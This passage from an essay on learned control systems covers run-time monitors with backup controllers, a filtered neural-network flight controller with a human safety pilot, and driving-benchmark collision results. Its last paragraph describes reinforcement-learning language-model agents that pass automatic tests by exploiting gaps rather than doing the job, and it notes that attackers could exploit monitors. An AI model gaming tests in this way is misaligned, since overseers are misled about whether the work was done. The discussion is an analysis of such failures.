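The system starts in $S$. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the learned action keeps the system in $S$, or the backup controller, which engineers have proved keeps it there, takes over. The system therefore never leaves $S$. This proof of safety holds for any learned policy, even one that chooses its actions at random.

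For example, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and the backup controller brakes at 8 m/s². A car travelling at $v$ metres per second then needs a distance of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 8}$$

to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), this is about 14.1 metres. If the car is 20 metres away and the policy wants to keep its speed for another tenth of a second, the monitor allows it, because 18.5 metres will remain. At 15 metres only 13.5 would remain, so the backup brakes and the car stops with almost a metre to spare.

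If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 28.1 metres to stop. Braking from 15 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about braking force would be false. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements, on a monitor that finishes its calculation in time, and on a definition of $S$ that includes every relevant danger. It doesn't show that the system will complete its task, since a car that brakes whenever anything moves might never reach its destination.

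Aircraft need a different backup, because most of them cannot stop in the air. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a design for flight testing a neural network that issues pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands. If a command would break the limits on where the aircraft may fly or how close it may come to a collision, a filter replaces it with the closest safe one:

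$$u_t = \arg\min_{u \in U_{\text{safe}}} \lVert u - u_t^{\text{learned}} \rVert$$

where $U_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of commands that respect those limits. This usually interferes less than handing over control completely. There is a second layer of protection too. A separate monitor switches to a human safety pilot if the reported position shows that the aircraft has broken preset limits, or if the pilot asks for control. A wrong position report could defeat both automatic checks, so the pilot's ability to take over independently matters. The paper is an analysis of hazards in the design and does not measure how well the network flies.

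Mosaic applies a similar idea to driving, without a proof. It rejects any plan that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other vehicles keep their speed and direction. If it rejects both planners' plans, the car brakes at 8 m/s². The table shows the number of at-fault collisions in Val14's 1,118 scenarios with reactive traffic.

| System | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
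| PDM-Closed with its original safety check | 25 |
| FlowDrive* with its original safety check | 25 |
| Both planners without a check | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's check | 15 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's check | 16 |

The hand-written check and the stronger brakes account for the reduction in collisions. Adding the second planner did not prevent more collisions, but it improved the overall driving score. The emergency brake was needed in only 0.12% of steps, so the check rarely interfered with driving.

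Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 remaining collisions to unavoidable faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin with the cars already touching, and two to the other driver. The other four came from noise in the recorded positions and from the simple forecast, which doesn't account for other cars turning or accelerating. Those four are failures of the monitor, and improving the learned planner would not necessarily have prevented them.

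### What each side would have to show

The case for learned systems is that they may be safer overall even if some of their failures are strange. The expected number of crashes is

$$\sum_i f_i c_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often situation $i$ occurs and $c_i$ is the chance that the system crashes in it. Suppose a rule-based car crashes ten times in a million trips. A learned car crashes six times in ordinary traffic and also crashes every time it meets one odd arrangement of vehicles, which occurs once in a million trips. The learned car is safer, with seven crashes to ten. Rejecting it because of its one absurd failure would cost three more crashes per million trips.

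The result changes if somebody can create the odd arrangement on purpose. If they do so ten times, the learned car crashes 17 times in all, while the rule-based car still crashes ten times if it handles that arrangement correctly. A wargame opponent chooses situations to defeat the system, as the Go adversaries did, but nobody does this in ordinary traffic. The lesson from games therefore applies much more strongly to military and security uses than to everyday driving.

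Supporters of a learned driving system need a long record of driving among real people in varied places, using the same software version the public will use. The calculation is much the same as for games without a loss. If incidents occur at random at a steady rate, confirming a claimed average distance between them with 95% confidence takes about three times that distance without an incident. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow's figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, which would take about 9 million incident-free kilometres on real roads to confirm. The simulated traffic consisted of copies of the policy itself, so the figure is closer to a self-play result than to a test against unfamiliar opponents.

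Supporters of rules need comparable evidence that the rules work in cases the programmer did not have in mind. Being able to read the rules is not enough. PDM-Closed scored 92.8 on familiar roads but 57.0 in Munich. Supporters of cautious rules also have to show that slowing down or stopping is safe in the situation, which it was not for Look's planner when another car steered at it.

A fair comparison would give both systems the same perception and have equally well-funded teams search for weaknesses in each. Canevaro and colleagues tested planners under random disturbances and did not look for the worst ones, so their results don't show how the planners would perform against an attacker. An attacker could also exploit the monitor in a run-time assurance system, for instance by repeatedly triggering emergency stops, so the search should include the monitor.

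Test results can be similarly misleading about language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. If an agent is rewarded for writing programs that pass automatic tests, training favours any program that passes, including one that exploits a gap in the tests without doing the job. Adding more tests with the same gap would only make the agent's record look better. Someone has to check the work by other means, much as Sisask and colleagues found the red-light trick by watching the car drive.
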